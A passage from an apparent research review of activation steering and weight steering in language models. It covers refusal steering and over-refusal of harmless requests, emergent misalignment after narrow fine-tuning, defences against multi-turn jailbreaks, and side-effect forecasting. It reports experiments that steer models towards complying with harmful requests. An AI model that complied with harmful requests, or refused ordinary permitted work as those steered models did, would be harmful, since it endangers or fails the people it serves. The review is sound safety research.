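Indirect evidence comes from *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (Becker, Chu and Lao, 2026), which sets one steering strength per prompt. The method measures how similar the prompt's activations are to the steering vector, uses this similarity to decide which range of strengths to sample, and keeps the strength that changes the answer most in the intended direction. This moved behaviour in the intended direction on over 77 per cent of prompts in ten multiple-choice datasets, though in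 some cases more than a fifth of prompts did not show the intended effect. Selecting the strength also requires knowing which answer shows the behaviour, and developers usually have no such answer to check against for a new open-ended prompt.

FLAS's scores vary more between prompts for the same concept (standard deviation 0.43) than between concepts (0.24). Some of that variation is noise, because Jin and colleagues sampled only one reply per prompt. Even so, letting the push depend on every activation hasn't made steering uniform across prompts.

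A direct test would take behaviours on which constant vectors often fail, add open-ended prompts for each, and apply one learned direction in three ways: with a constant strength, with a gate that can't go negative, and with a strength that can go negative. All three should have the same average strength, so that none does better just because it steers harder. Researchers would steer every prompt at several values of α, sample enough replies to tell a negative slope from noise, and count the prompts whose replies move the right way, the wrong way or not at all. The constant vector should fail on roughly a third of prompts, as Braun found. If it fails much less often, the prompts are too easy.

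The test also needs a control that keeps the gate's strengths but assigns them to tokens at random. If the shuffled gate worked just as well, the benefit would come from steering a few tokens strongly, not from choosing which ones. HyperSteer and FLAS should be tested on the same prompts, because they can change the direction as well as the strength. If they succeeded on prompts where no strength worked, those failures would come from using a single direction, which better gates would not fix.

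## The same examples used for a steering vector and for fine-tuning

A steering method with a learned direction and a gate is a lot like fine-tuning, so a developer may wonder whether to fine-tune instead. Many comparisons can't answer this because the two methods were trained on different examples, and the better result may only reflect better data. A fair test uses the same examples for both methods and increases the strength of each until the model's other abilities suffer.

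### Steering the weights

Constanza Fierro and Fabien Roger (2025), in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, gave fine-tuning a form that makes such a test easier. Their method, contrastive weight steering, fine-tunes one copy of a model towards a behaviour and another copy against it. It then subtracts the second set of weights from the first and adds the scaled difference to the original model. The formulas for weight steering and activation steering have the same shape:

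θ' = θ₀ + α(θ⁺ − θ⁻)

h' = h + αv

Here θ₀ is the original weights, and θ⁺ and θ⁻ are the weights of the two fine-tuned copies. Subtracting cancels whatever both copies learned, such as the format of the training replies.

The two changes act differently inside the model. If a layer multiplies its input h by a matrix W, changing the matrix gives

(W + αΔW)h = Wh + αΔWh

The added term, αΔWh, depends on h, whereas αv is the same for every input. Suppose ΔW has the rows (1, −1) and (0, 0). Then ΔWh is (1, 0) for an activation of (2, 1), the opposite, (−1, 0), for (1, 2), and zero for (1, 1). A weight change could therefore move behaviour the right way on prompts where a constant vector moves it the wrong way, if training finds such a change. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, point out that adding a constant vector is equivalent to changing only the layer's bias, the fixed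 list of numbers that many layers add to their output.

However, changing weights can't do everything that steering can. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares weight changes with steering methods that compute the change to an activation from the activation itself. A layer outputs x + F(x), where x is its input and F(x) is what it computes. Fine-tuning the last matrix in F can turn this into x + aF(x), but it leaves x unchanged. Steering after the addition can turn the output into b(x + F(x)), which scales both terms.

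Suppose F(x) is x for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones, and the layer should output 3 for both 3 and −3. For −3, F(x) is 0, so the fine-tuned layer outputs −3 whatever a is. Steering with b = −1 gets −3 right but turns 3 into −6. Using both, with a = −2 and b = −1, gives 3 for both inputs. In practice, Adila and colleagues' steering method came within 0.2 to 0.9 per cent of full fine-tuning's accuracy, averaged over tasks and models, while training 0.04 per cent as many parameters. Training weights and activations together improved on either alone by up to 3.8 per cent. None of this applies to steering with a constant vector, because adding a constant can't scale anything.

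### Refusal in six models

Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-ΔΘ*, re-implemented weight steering to make six Llama and Gemma models (1 to 12 billion weights) refuse five kinds of request: crime, hate speech, health advice, legal advice and sexual content. For each kind, they fine-tuned one copy of the model on 700 requests followed by refusals and another on the same requests followed by agreement. They then counted refusals on 500 new requests of that kind and 500 harmless ones.

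Activation steering made the models refuse 65 to 90 per cent of the crime requests, but also 22 to 68 per cent of the harmless ones. With weight steering, limited to one matrix per layer, they refused 71 to 87 per cent of the crime requests and only 3 to 18 per cent of the harmless ones.

This is a large advantage for weight steering, but the two methods used different data. The weight-steered copies learned from harmful requests, whereas Kasliwal and colleagues made the activation vector from 100 harmless instructions, each followed by many different refusals or agreements. They were in effect looking for a direction for refusing harmless requests, and the activation-steered models did refuse them.

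A constant vector would probably refuse too many harmless requests even with matched data, because it shifts the activations by the same amount on every prompt. Kasliwal and colleagues also tested conditional activation steering, which adds the vector only if the prompt's activation resembles those of harmful requests. In Llama-3.1-8B, conditional steering refused 82 per cent of crime requests and 2 per cent of harmless ones, while weight steering refused 86 per cent and 15 per cent. In Llama-3.2-1B, the condition failed, and the model refused almost half of the harmless requests.

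The table shows how much weight steering could change refusal rates in Gemma-3-4B, this time with LoRA applied to every weight matrix. Each cell gives the percentages of harmful and harmless requests refused, in that order. The last column gives results for a model that Kasliwal and colleagues fine-tuned only towards refusal, without subtracting anything.

| Category | α = 1 | α = 1.5 | α = 2 | α = 2.5 | Refusal training only |
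|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 83.6 / 2.2 | 96.0 / 7.8 | 99.2 / 42.0 | – | 99.8 / 57.0 |
| Hate speech | 86.4 / 1.0 | 92.4 / 1.4 | 96.8 / 4.2 | 98.6 / 23.8 | 99.6 / 18.6 |
| Health advice | 47.2 / 4.2 | 89.0 / 40.2 | 99.0 / 89.2 | 99.8 / 96.8 | 99.4 / 83.4 |
| Legal advice | 23.8 / 3.2 | 81.8 / 34.4 | 96.6 / 86.4 | 99.4 / 95.6 | 99.2 / 90.8 |
| Sexual content | 83.0 / 3.6 | 99.0 / 32.2 | 100.0 / 82.0 | 100.0 / 95.0 | 99.6 / 68.6 |

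The usable range of strengths ends abruptly. On health advice, raising the strength from 1 to 1.5 increases refusals of harmless requests from 4 to 40 per cent. Weight steering evidently has the same problem as activation steering, although on crime it gets much further before the problem starts.

The benefit of using θ⁺ − θ⁻ may come from choosing a moderate strength rather than from subtracting the opposite model. Kasliwal and colleagues conclude from the last column that training only towards refusal produces a useless model, but they ran that model only at full strength, and a developer can scale θ⁺ − θ₀ as easily as θ⁺ − θ⁻. Where the two methods refuse about the same number of harmful requests, they also refuse roughly the same number of harmless ones, and training only towards refusal does slightly better on hate speech and health advice.

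Their own method changes less than 5 per cent of the weights, in parts of the model that seem to matter for refusal. For the crime category in Llama-3.1-8B, this cut refusals of harmless requests from 15.4 to 2.6 per cent, but refusals of harmful ones also fell by about two points. The method also generalised beyond its training requests. On WildJailbreak, a set of prompts designed to get around refusals, the refusal rate rose from 32 per cent to between 53 and 92 per cent, depending on the category used in training. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, changed by at most 1.5 points, but scores on a test of following precise instructions fell by up to 8.5. These tests compare the edited model with the original, not with activation steering.

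### Vectors and LoRA with the same training

Xu and colleagues come closest to a matched comparison. They trained a constant vector, a LoRA and an unrestricted change to one weight matrix on the same examples, with the same training objectives, at the same layer of Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They used plain text prediction, RePS and their own objective, SPLIT. SPLIT rewards the model for giving both the target answer and its opposite high probability, which is meant to preserve fluency, and penalises it if the target answer isn't more probable than the opposite by a set margin.

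The table gives overall scores out of 2 on ten AxBench concepts, with 64 training examples per concept.

| Method | Gemma, text | Gemma, RePS | Gemma, SPLIT | Qwen, text | Qwen, RePS | Qwen, SPLIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One weight matrix | 1.45 | 1.64 | 1.62 | 1.13 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| LoRA | 1.52 | 1.65 | 1.64 | 1.32 | 1.40 | 1.64 |
| Trained vector | 1.45 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.58 | 1.64 | 1.65 |

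The trained vector performs about as well as LoRA on Gemma and better on Qwen under two of the three objectives. A difference-in-means vector computed from the same data scored only 1.06 and 1.00. On a multiple-choice test of psychopathic tendencies, it reached 53 and 55 per cent, barely above the unsteered models' 50 per cent, while trained vectors reached between 88 and 99 per cent. A study that compares fine-tuning with difference in means therefore mostly measures the benefit of training.

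The scores come from only eight test questions per concept, drawn from the same set as the training examples, so they are weak evidence of generalisation. Xu and colleagues also applied LoRA to only one matrix in one layer. This keeps the comparison simple, but a developer would normally use LoRA in many layers, where it could do more. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares fine-tuning with steering on a different kind of task, judging arguments by their logic rather than their plausibility. It reports that fine-tuning beat steering by at most five points in five of six comparisons on Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

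To see how far each method could go, Xu and colleagues varied its strength and measured the probability of two prepared answers, P⁺ for the one with the behaviour and P⁻ for its opposite. They calculated

preference = log(P⁺ / P⁻)

utility = log((P⁺ + P⁻) / (1 − P⁺ − P⁻))

Preference measures the behaviour, and utility is meant to measure whether the model can still give a sensible answer of either kind. With all three methods, preference rose steadily and then levelled off, while utility was highest near zero strength and fell as strength increased. The trade-off between behaviour and competence is not unique to activation steering. However, utility is a crude measure because it also falls when the model words an equally good answer differently.

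### Attacks unlike the training data

Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, ran a much harder test of generalisation. They had Claude Opus 5 write roughly 18,000 stories and advice conversations based on Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models, and a similar number based on a handbook about careful work that contained no moral values. None of the documents included a harmful request. They trained a LoRA and a gated steering method with the same form as PSR on each collection, then subtracted the handbook version of each method from the principles version. For the gated method, they subtracted the handbook version's push from the principles version's push at each token.

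The comparison between LoRA and gated steering is well matched. Both methods used the same data and training loss, and each got a 16-trial search for training settings. They also trained a similar number of parameters, about 426,000 for LoRA and 330,000 for gated steering. Most tests used Qwen3.5-4B.

Gated steering and LoRA each raised the share of successful defences by about 30 percentage points against attackers who work towards a harmful request over several messages. A refusal vector made with difference in means achieved less than a third of that increase. LoRA had the better trade-off because it beat the refusal vector at every strength, while gated steering beat it only at strengths of 1 or more, where it also refused more harmless requests. Both methods also outperformed system prompts, which became less effective when long passages of unrelated text separated them from the attack.

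At a strength of 1, the two methods increased refusals of harmless requests by 10 to 18 points. Knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, but coding and the use of software tools got worse. In three other model families the effects were somewhat smaller and more variable.

The subtraction is harder to interpret here because training on the handbook alone made the model more willing to comply with harmful requests. Subtracting that change removes the effects of format but also pushes the model towards refusal, so some of the gain may be extra refusal rather than better judgement. The study shows that gated steering can approach LoRA, but it didn't test whether a constant vector trained on these documents could do the same.

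### Steering during fine-tuning

Steering can also protect a model during fine-tuning. Models trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with hidden security flaws, sometimes start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. A developer can subtract a vector for the unwanted trait after training. *Persona Vectors* (Chen et al., 2025) instead proposes adding the vector during training and removing it when training ends.

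Adding an "evil" vector during fine-tuning can prevent the model from learning to be evil. Suppose the bad examples reward a shift of 5 units along the evil direction. If the vector already supplies those 5 units, training will do little to build the shift into the weights, and removing the vector afterwards removes the shift.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) tested this independently on Qwen2.5-7B in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. They computed the vector as the difference between the model's mean activations when it answered under an evil system prompt and under a helpful one. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers after training on each of four sets of bad examples. The last two columns cover new questions on the training subject, which show whether the model still learned what the data taught.

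| Training data | General, no vector | General, vector | Same subject, no vector | Same subject, vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.1 | 51.6 | 51.3 |
| Legal | 25.3 | 1.0 | 22.7 | 3.9 |
| Medical | 19.8 | 0.2 | 51.7 | 29.7 |
| Security | 26.3 | 1.8 | 16.8 | 6.2 |

The vector reduced emergent misalignment by 96.6 per cent on average, but on three of the four subjects it also blocked much of the intended learning. That learning was itself undesirable, such as giving bad legal advice, but the result suggests that the vector could also interfere with harmless training that pushes the model in a similar direction. It didn't interfere with training on ordinary tasks. The model learned to answer questions in Faroese slightly better with the vector (49 per cent correct) than without it (42 per cent).

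But reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers it produces itself, worked better without the vector. On its own, it raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B on school mathematics from 66 to 91 per cent. With the vector added at strength 1, the model learned nothing, and at strength 5 its accuracy fell to 38 per cent. The steered model probably produced too few good answers to learn from.

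Kaczér and colleagues note that an earlier study reduced emergent misalignment by about 85 per cent by steering SAE features after training. That study used a different model and kind of direction, so timing may not explain the difference in results. Steering after training also has an ongoing drawback, because the vector stays in place whenever the model runs. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), which corrects misalignment after fine-tuning, found that uniform steering damaged general abilities more than its two other methods did.

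Other methods need no vector. In Kaczér and colleagues' tests, mixing in 5 per cent of carefully chosen ordinary examples worked almost as well (a 94.3 per cent reduction) and did not impair learning on the training subject. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) stopped training early. In models including DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, an average of 93 per cent of the task learning took place before misalignment appeared.

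### What to hold equal

Equal data means using the same examples in the same roles, which the refusal comparison shows is easy to get wrong. Equal compute is harder to define. Difference in means needs only a single pass through the examples. A trained vector performs well but needs the same kind of repeated training as LoRA, which removes much of steering's compute saving.

Tuning effort should include the choice of strength, since a scaled fine-tune and a full-strength one can behave like different methods. Results also depend on the limit set on lost ability. In *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), 37.5 per cent of contrastive-vector settings passed on new data with a 1 per cent limit and 72.7 per cent with a 3 per cent limit, with hardly any further increase at 5 per cent. Settings that passed could still damage abilities that the limit didn't cover. The same limit should apply to fine-tuning,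 because LoRA has side effects too. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, LoRA reduces instruction-following more than a good prompt does.

Steering is reversible, as its supporters often mention, and so is a LoRA that the developer keeps separate from the weights. Lowet and Kurzeja changed the LoRA's strength while the model was in use, as they did for steering. The change stops being reversible only when a developer writes it into the weights, and even that doesn't make the new behaviour permanent. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) found that later fine-tuning could bring back much of the old behaviour while undoing, on average, only 0.4 per cent of the edit. A developer therefore can't confirm that the steering still works by checking that the edit is still there.

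Even when it scores lower, a constant vector is very small and its effects are easier to predict. Xu and colleagues fitted curves for preference against strength on training questions and used them to predict results on test questions. For trained vectors, the curves explained between 65 and 98 per cent of the variation in each of 12 tests. For unrestricted weight changes, they did about as well in seven of 12 tests but worse than guessing the mean in the other five, including all four on AxBench concepts. Predictability matters to a developer who wants to change the strength in use without testing every setting.

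### A matched test on larger models

None of these matched comparisons uses a model with more than 9 billion weights. In larger models, fine-tuning may work better if it can draw on more of the information stored in the model, or vectors may work better if the model represents behaviours more cleanly. An experiment on open models of about 70 and 235 billion weights could test this.

For each of several behaviours, researchers would apply five methods to the same contrastive pairs: difference in means, a trained constant vector, a gated vector, a LoRA across all layers and contrastive weight steering. They would also test the model fine-tuned only towards the behaviour, at several strengths, to check whether subtracting the model fine-tuned in the opposite direction helps. Every method would get the same number of tuning runs, and the researchers would report the largest change in behaviour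 each achieves when the model loses 1, 3 and 5 per cent of its ability. The tests would become steadily less like the training examples, moving from new questions to open-ended requests, other languages and long conversations. The researchers would also count the prompts on which each method makes behaviour worse. If LoRA beat the constant vector but not the gated one, its advantage would come from adapting to the input, and developers could get that advantage without changing the weights.

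Researchers could use the same models to determine whether to steer against an unwanted trait during fine-tuning or afterwards. They would fine-tune on data known to cause emergent misalignment, apply the same vector at one stage or the other, and compare both methods with early stopping. They should compare the versions at equal levels of task learning, because a method might otherwise appear to prevent misalignment only because the model learned less.

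## Measuring and forecasting side effects across 67 behaviours

A steering vector for thoroughness could leave a model's accuracy intact but change how often it admits uncertainty, asks questions or warns about risks. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, looked for such changes on a much larger scale than earlier work. They steered three small models towards dozens of behaviours, scored every reply on 67 behaviours, and tried to predict the side effects from the unsteered model alone.

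### The cross-effect matrix

Ong and colleagues steered Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B on 67 behaviours, including asking clarifying questions, writing unit tests, using analogies, showing empathy and refusing borderline requests. For each behaviour, they made a difference-in-means vector from about 50 contrastive pairs and added it at one layer near the middle of the model.

A side effect on empathy can't appear in a reply about sorting a list. The study therefore used six sets of 16 prompts, covering ambiguous requests, coding, questions about a document, upset users, creative writing and borderline-harmful requests. An ambiguous request such as "Book me a flight" gives the model a reason to ask a question.

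For each vector, they first found the widest range of strengths, negative and positive, at which the text did not degenerate. They then generated four replies to every prompt at each of five strengths in that range. With 67 vectors, 96 prompts and 20 replies per prompt, they generated about 128,000 replies per model. A larger model, Gemma-4-31B, judged each reply on every behaviour from 1 to 4. Each score is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. For example, a probability of 0.6 for a 3 and 0.4 for a 4 gives a score of 3.4.

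For each vector i and behaviour j, they fitted a line to the scores on each prompt, as Tan and colleagues did for steerability, and averaged the slopes:

M_ij = average over prompts of the slope of score j against the strength of vector i

Δ_ij = w_i M_ij

Here w_i is the width of the vector's range of strengths. If the range runs from −0.04 to 0.04 and the slope is 2.5, the change Δ is 0.08 × 2.5 = 0.2 points. Δ is the difference between the strongest steering against the behaviour and the strongest steering towards it, so the change from the unsteered model is about half as large.

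These values form the cross-effect matrix, which has a row for each vector and a column for each behaviour that the judge scored. Ong and colleagues analysed only the vectors that reliably changed their target behaviour, which left 52 for each Gemma model and 47 for Qwen. They kept the other behaviours as columns because a behaviour that researchers can't steer may still change when they steer something else.

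### Many side effects, one main pattern

In Gemma-3-4B, 33 per cent of the pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, and in the other two models about half did. A typical vector changed 22 to 33 other behaviours. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points, but some were much larger. These are among the largest in Gemma-3-4B:

| Steered towards | Side effect on | Change in score |
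|---|---|---|
| Explaining policies clearly | Initiative | +1.09 |
| Resolving the user's problem | Giving examples | +1.04 |
| Minimal answers | Giving examples | −0.92 |
| Adding security measures to code | Initiative | +0.92 |
| Explaining policies clearly | Punchy advertising copy | −0.89 |

Noise doesn't explain these results. When Ong and colleagues built the matrix twice from separate halves of the prompts, the two versions had rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.86, and at least 99 of the 100 largest effects in each half had the same sign in the other. Random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. That control was limited, since it used one random seed and covered only six entries of the matrix. Random vectors have also had large effects in another setting.

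The side effects are also far from independent of one another. A single pattern accounts for about 64 per cent of the variance in each model's matrix. Vectors that raise initiative also tend to raise the number of examples and the amount of step-by-step explanation, and to make replies less punchy and minimal. Other vectors do the reverse. To a first approximation,

Δ_ij ≈ a_i b_j

where a_i is how much vector i makes the model elaborate and b_j is how much behaviour j rises or falls with elaboration.

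The judge might give longer replies higher scores on many behaviours, so Ong and colleagues ran two checks. The main pattern accounted for only about 9 to 10 per cent of the variance in the scores of unsteered replies, so the behaviours don't normally rise and fall together to this extent. The pattern also remained after they corrected the scores for reply length. Still, the vectors that produced the pattern most strongly were nearly always those that changed reply length most, with a correlation of at least 0.93.

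The way the vectors were made may contribute to this pattern. Many of the 67 behaviours are additions to a basic answer, such as examples, tests, caveats or next steps. Prompting the model for any of them also prompts it to write more, and the difference in means would capture both the behaviour and the extra length. If so, contrastive pairs matched for length and detail should weaken the pattern, which would be easy to test.

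Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, found something similar in a larger model, Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B. The model worked as an agent that could search the web, run code or ask the user for help. Vectors for five traits, including autonomy, persistence and deference, mainly changed whether it acted by itself or turned to the user. Even the deference vector made it ask for help less often. Yap's scoring weakens this evidence for a shared pattern, because it defined autonomy as never asking the user and deference as asking at least once, so the two measures had to move in opposite directions.

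In Ong and colleagues' data, between 43 and 50 per cent of the significant side effects came mostly from something other than elaboration, the main pattern. A developer who corrected for elaboration would therefore remove much of the total change but leave many individual side effects.

### Why similar vectors are a poor guide

Developers often look for side effects by computing the cosine similarity between two steering vectors. If the vector for concise answers is at right angles to the one for refusal, they conclude that steering towards concision won't affect refusal. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) still uses a table of these cosines to measure how far steering one value "leaks" into others.

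This check can't represent side effects that depend on which of two behaviours is steered, because the cosine similarity of two vectors is the same in either order. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards uncertainty disclosure made it less thorough, plausibly because a thorough answer includes caveats, while an answer that is mostly caveats covers less of the subject. A positive cosine similarity would predict that each vector raises the other behaviour, and a negative one that each lowers it, so either would get one of the two effects wrong. Any measure that gives one number for a pair regardless of order has the same limitation.

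Among pairs where both effects were significant, 18 to 26 per cent had opposite signs. Ong and colleagues retested the opposite-sign pairs and confirmed 39 of 39 in Gemma-3-4B, 89 of 90 in Gemma-3-12B and 46 of 53 in Qwen.

Prompts also have asymmetric side effects. In *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) told eight models to adopt one of 13 styles and had a judge compare the replies with neutral ones. In everyday conversation, asking for helpful replies made them more outgoing, but asking for outgoing replies made them less helpful. On average, 56 per cent of style pairs showed a significant side effect of at least ten percentage points. The similarity of the two style names explained only 13 per cent of the variation. Asymmetric effects therefore don't come only from adding vectors, and may reflect how models have learned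 to combine styles.

Asymmetry is only part of the problem with cosine similarity. A symmetric measure could still predict the signs of 87 to 91 per cent of side effects, by getting both effects right in every same-sign pair and one right in every opposite-sign pair. Real cosines do far worse. When Ong and colleagues held out each behaviour in turn, ordinary cosine similarity explained 6 per cent of the variance in side effects in Gemma-3-4B, 1 per cent in Gemma-3-12B and 19 per cent in Qwen. The best of several refinements reached 23 per cent, but the best refinement varied between models, and a developer would have to measure the side effects to know which to use.

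The check also failed for refusal, where developers are most likely to rely on it. In all three models, similarity to the refusal vector was slightly negatively correlated with the measured effect on refusal. The samples were too small to show that the true correlation is zero, but large enough to rule out the moderately strong positive correlation that a safety check would need.

Other studies also suggest that the similarity between two vectors is a weak guide to side effects. In Yap's model, the vectors for eagerness to use tools and for willingness to take risks were almost at right angles, with a cosine of −0.017, yet both made the model ask the user for help less often. *ORBIT* (2026) reports that the same pair of vectors can be aligned at one layer and strongly opposed at another, so the measured similarity depends on which layer the developer chooses. Similarity does sometimes predict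 side effects correctly. In *PERSONA* (2026), the vectors for nervousness and carelessness were positively correlated, and steering towards nervousness raised carelessness by 18 per cent as much as it raised nervousness. Even a weakly informative measure can be expected to succeed in a few cases like this.

### Forecasting without steering

Ong and colleagues' alternative represents the steered behaviour by the vector that the experimenter adds to the model's activations, and the other behaviour by a probe used to recognise that behaviour in the activations. The forecast has four steps.

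1. Run the unsteered model on ordinary prompts, record its activations at the steered layer and at another layer four or five layers later, and have the judge score the replies. This took between 1,288 and 2,039 replies per model.
2. Fit a matrix W that predicts the later activation from the earlier one.
3. For each behaviour j, fit a probe r_j, a list of weights that predicts the judge's score from the later activation.
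4. Multiply the steering vector v_i by W, then take the product of the result with r_j.

The reasoning behind the last step is short. If the later activation is roughly Wh plus a constant, then adding αv_i to h gives

W(h + αv_i) = Wh + αWv_i

so the later activation shifts by αWv_i. The probe's predicted score then changes by α(r_j · Wv_i), and the forecast for the slope is

predicted M_ij = r_j · Wv_i

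Swapping the behaviours gives r_i · Wv_j, which is usually a different number. In an example with two-entry activations, the thoroughness vector is (1, 0) and the uncertainty vector is (0, 1). Their cosine is 0, which predicts no side effect in either direction. The probes are (1, −0.5) for thoroughness and (0.5, 1) for uncertainty, and W adds half of the first entry to the second and changes nothing else. W turns the thoroughness vector into (1, 0.5), whose product with the uncertainty probe is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The uncertainty vector stays (0, 1), and its product with the thoroughness probe is −0.5. The forecast has the right sign for both effects.

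Ong and colleagues tested the forecast on behaviours whose side effects they had held back. The next table gives the rank correlation between predicted and measured side effects for new steering vectors. The last two methods in it need steering results, so they are not true forecasts.

| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.145 | 0.135 | 0.282 |
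| Probes without W | 0.288 | 0.338 | 0.248 |
| Full forecast | 0.354 | 0.393 | 0.352 |
| Probes on the real shift from steering | 0.327 | 0.447 | 0.343 |
| Copying the most similar tested vector | 0.466 | 0.518 | 0.523 |

The forecast clearly beats cosine similarity, but its correlations of 0.35 to 0.39 are far below the maximum of 0.83 to 0.91 that measurement noise would allow. These results cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes detected well in unsteered text. Over all 67, the correlations fall to between 0.22 and 0.30.

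These forecasts are much less accurate than Billa's forecasts of intended effects, but those mostly concerned one-token answers. Intended effects on broader behaviours can be just as hard to predict. *What Can We Actually Steer?* found that the size of the gap between positive and negative activations had a correlation of only −0.05 with steering quality across 50 behaviours.

### Right signs and missed effects

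The main success Ong and colleagues report is predicting whether a behaviour will rise or fall. For the 10 per cent of side effects that the forecast ranked as largest, its predicted direction was right 68 per cent of the time in Gemma-3-4B, 78 per cent in Gemma-3-12B and 71 per cent in Qwen. Always guessing the more common direction was right 50 to 58 per cent of the time.

Cosine similarity, however, predicted the right sign in 66, 75 and 67 per cent of its own top-ranked cases. The forecast's lead of one to four points is too small to distinguish from chance in any of the models. Its advantages over cosine similarity are that it ranks whole sets of side effects better and covers behaviours that have no working steering vector.

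The forecast also misses most of the large effects, since its top-ranked tenth contained only 18 to 23 per cent of the effects that were actually in the largest tenth. When it did pick out a large effect, it predicted the right sign at least 90 per cent of the time. It is therefore useful for warning of some large side effects, but not for ruling them out.

The forecast does not usefully predict how much a behaviour will change. That depends mostly on the behaviour itself, because some behaviours change under almost any steering. When behaviours were ranked by their average change under other vectors, 42 to 54 per cent of the top five did change a lot, compared with 25 to 34 per cent when they were ranked by the forecast. A developer who has already tested some vectors could use those averages to judge which behaviours are likely to change, and the forecast to judge in which direction.

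Most of the error comes from the probes. Ong and colleagues steered the models, measured the actual shift in activations and gave the same probes that shift instead of the one W predicted. This hardly helped in two of the three models. When they fitted new probes to measured side effects and tested them on new vectors, the correlation rose to between 0.65 and 0.70. The shift in activations therefore contains much more information about side effects than the original probes extract. Like the detectors in AxBench, the probes may rely on things that merely accompany a behaviour, which steering may leave unchanged. In an extreme case, Yap found that two probes predicted their traits equally well, but only one of the resulting vectors produced the behaviour when added.

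One way to improve the forecast with little extra work would be to train the probes partly on steered replies. The developer would steer the model with 10 or 20 vectors once, fit the probes to the results, and reuse the probes for every later vector in the same model. The forecast would then require some steering up front, but the developer still wouldn't have to test each new vector in full.

Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, attempted a similar forecast for 300 SAE features in each of four models. Duan measured how many other SAE features changed at a later layer, rather than changes in behaviour. Simple statistics, such as how close a feature's direction lies to its neighbours, predicted this with rank correlations between 0.38 and 0.63. The most useful statistic differed between models. In Llama-3.1-8B, features chosen because they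 were predicted to have few side effects disturbed 26 per cent fewer other features, relative to the size of their effect, than those predicted to have many. In Gemma-2-2B the difference was only 4 per cent. Side effects seem to be partly predictable for both kinds of vector, but the predictor has to be fitted again for each model.

All of Ong and colleagues' results depend on how the judge model interprets each behaviour. A second judge from another model family agreed closely with the first, with a rank correlation of 0.93, but two language models may misjudge a behaviour in the same way. One of the researchers also rated 20 replies for each of 15 important behaviours without seeing the judge's scores. Agreement with the judge reached the team's threshold of 0.70 on only four of the 15 behaviours, including empathy and the detection of harmful intent. Some of the disagreement will be noise,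 because there was only one rater and few replies per behaviour. But the low agreement leaves open whether people would notice many of the side effects in the judge's scores, especially those near the median of 0.2 points.

### Steering with less collateral damage

A developer could also try to prevent side effects instead of predicting them, for example by adding a second vector that pushes the affected behaviour back. Cho and colleagues tried this on styles that a prompt had changed by accident. The second vector moved the affected style 19 points in the desired direction on average but weakened the style they had asked for by 22 points. Asking for both styles in the prompt did better, with a correction of 29 points and a loss of 14, although that average includes two models they couldn't steer. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) found that some interference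 remained even after making the vectors perpendicular, and suggests that for warmth and sycophancy the cause was training examples that showed both traits at once.

*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents COAST, a method that adjusts each activation separately instead of adding the same vector to all of them. COAST fixes how closely the new activation must align with the steering direction, then searches for the activation that meets this requirement while disturbing everything else as little as possible.

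Let h be the original activation, x the new one and d the steering direction, all scaled to length 1. If f is the direction of some other feature, steering changes the activation along it by f · (x − h). Averaging the square of this change over all other features gives the collateral damage:

J(x) = (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

The matrix Σ records the penalty for moving in each direction. COAST minimises J while keeping the length of x at 1 and d · x at a chosen value. Nobody has a complete list of a model's features, so Nguyen and colleagues estimate Σ from the activations of 100,000 tokens of web text. Directions in which those activations tend to be large get a higher penalty.

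Take an activation with three entries, h = (0, 0.6, 0.8), and a steering direction d = (1, 0, 0), and require d · x = 0.6. The most direct solution is to rotate h straight towards d, a method called Slerp, which gives (0.6, 0.48, 0.64). Suppose now that a change in the third entry costs 25 times as much as one in the others. The damage from Slerp is

0.6² + 0.12² + 25 × 0.16² ≈ 1.01

COAST would choose roughly (0.6, 0.25, 0.76), which protects the third entry at the expense of the second:

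0.6² + 0.35² + 25 × 0.04² ≈ 0.52

Both solutions meet the same requirement, but the second does about half as much damage. If all directions were equally damaging, Slerp would be the best solution. In practice, COAST starts from the Slerp solution and takes one step towards lower damage. Text generation with COAST is 0.9 to 4 per cent slower than without steering.

Nguyen and colleagues steered four models with 3 to 14 billion weights to comply with harmful requests, then measured accuracy on six short tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. At the same rate of compliance, COAST kept accuracy up to 20 per cent higher than adding a vector did. The comparison with Slerp, averaged over all steering strengths, is much closer:

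| Model | Compliance, Slerp | Compliance, COAST | Accuracy, Slerp | Accuracy, COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.7% | 54.8% | 60.1% | 60.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.7% | 52.1% | 66.0% | 65.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.3% | 19.5% | 71.9% | 72.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.6% | 6.9% | 71.4% | 71.4% |

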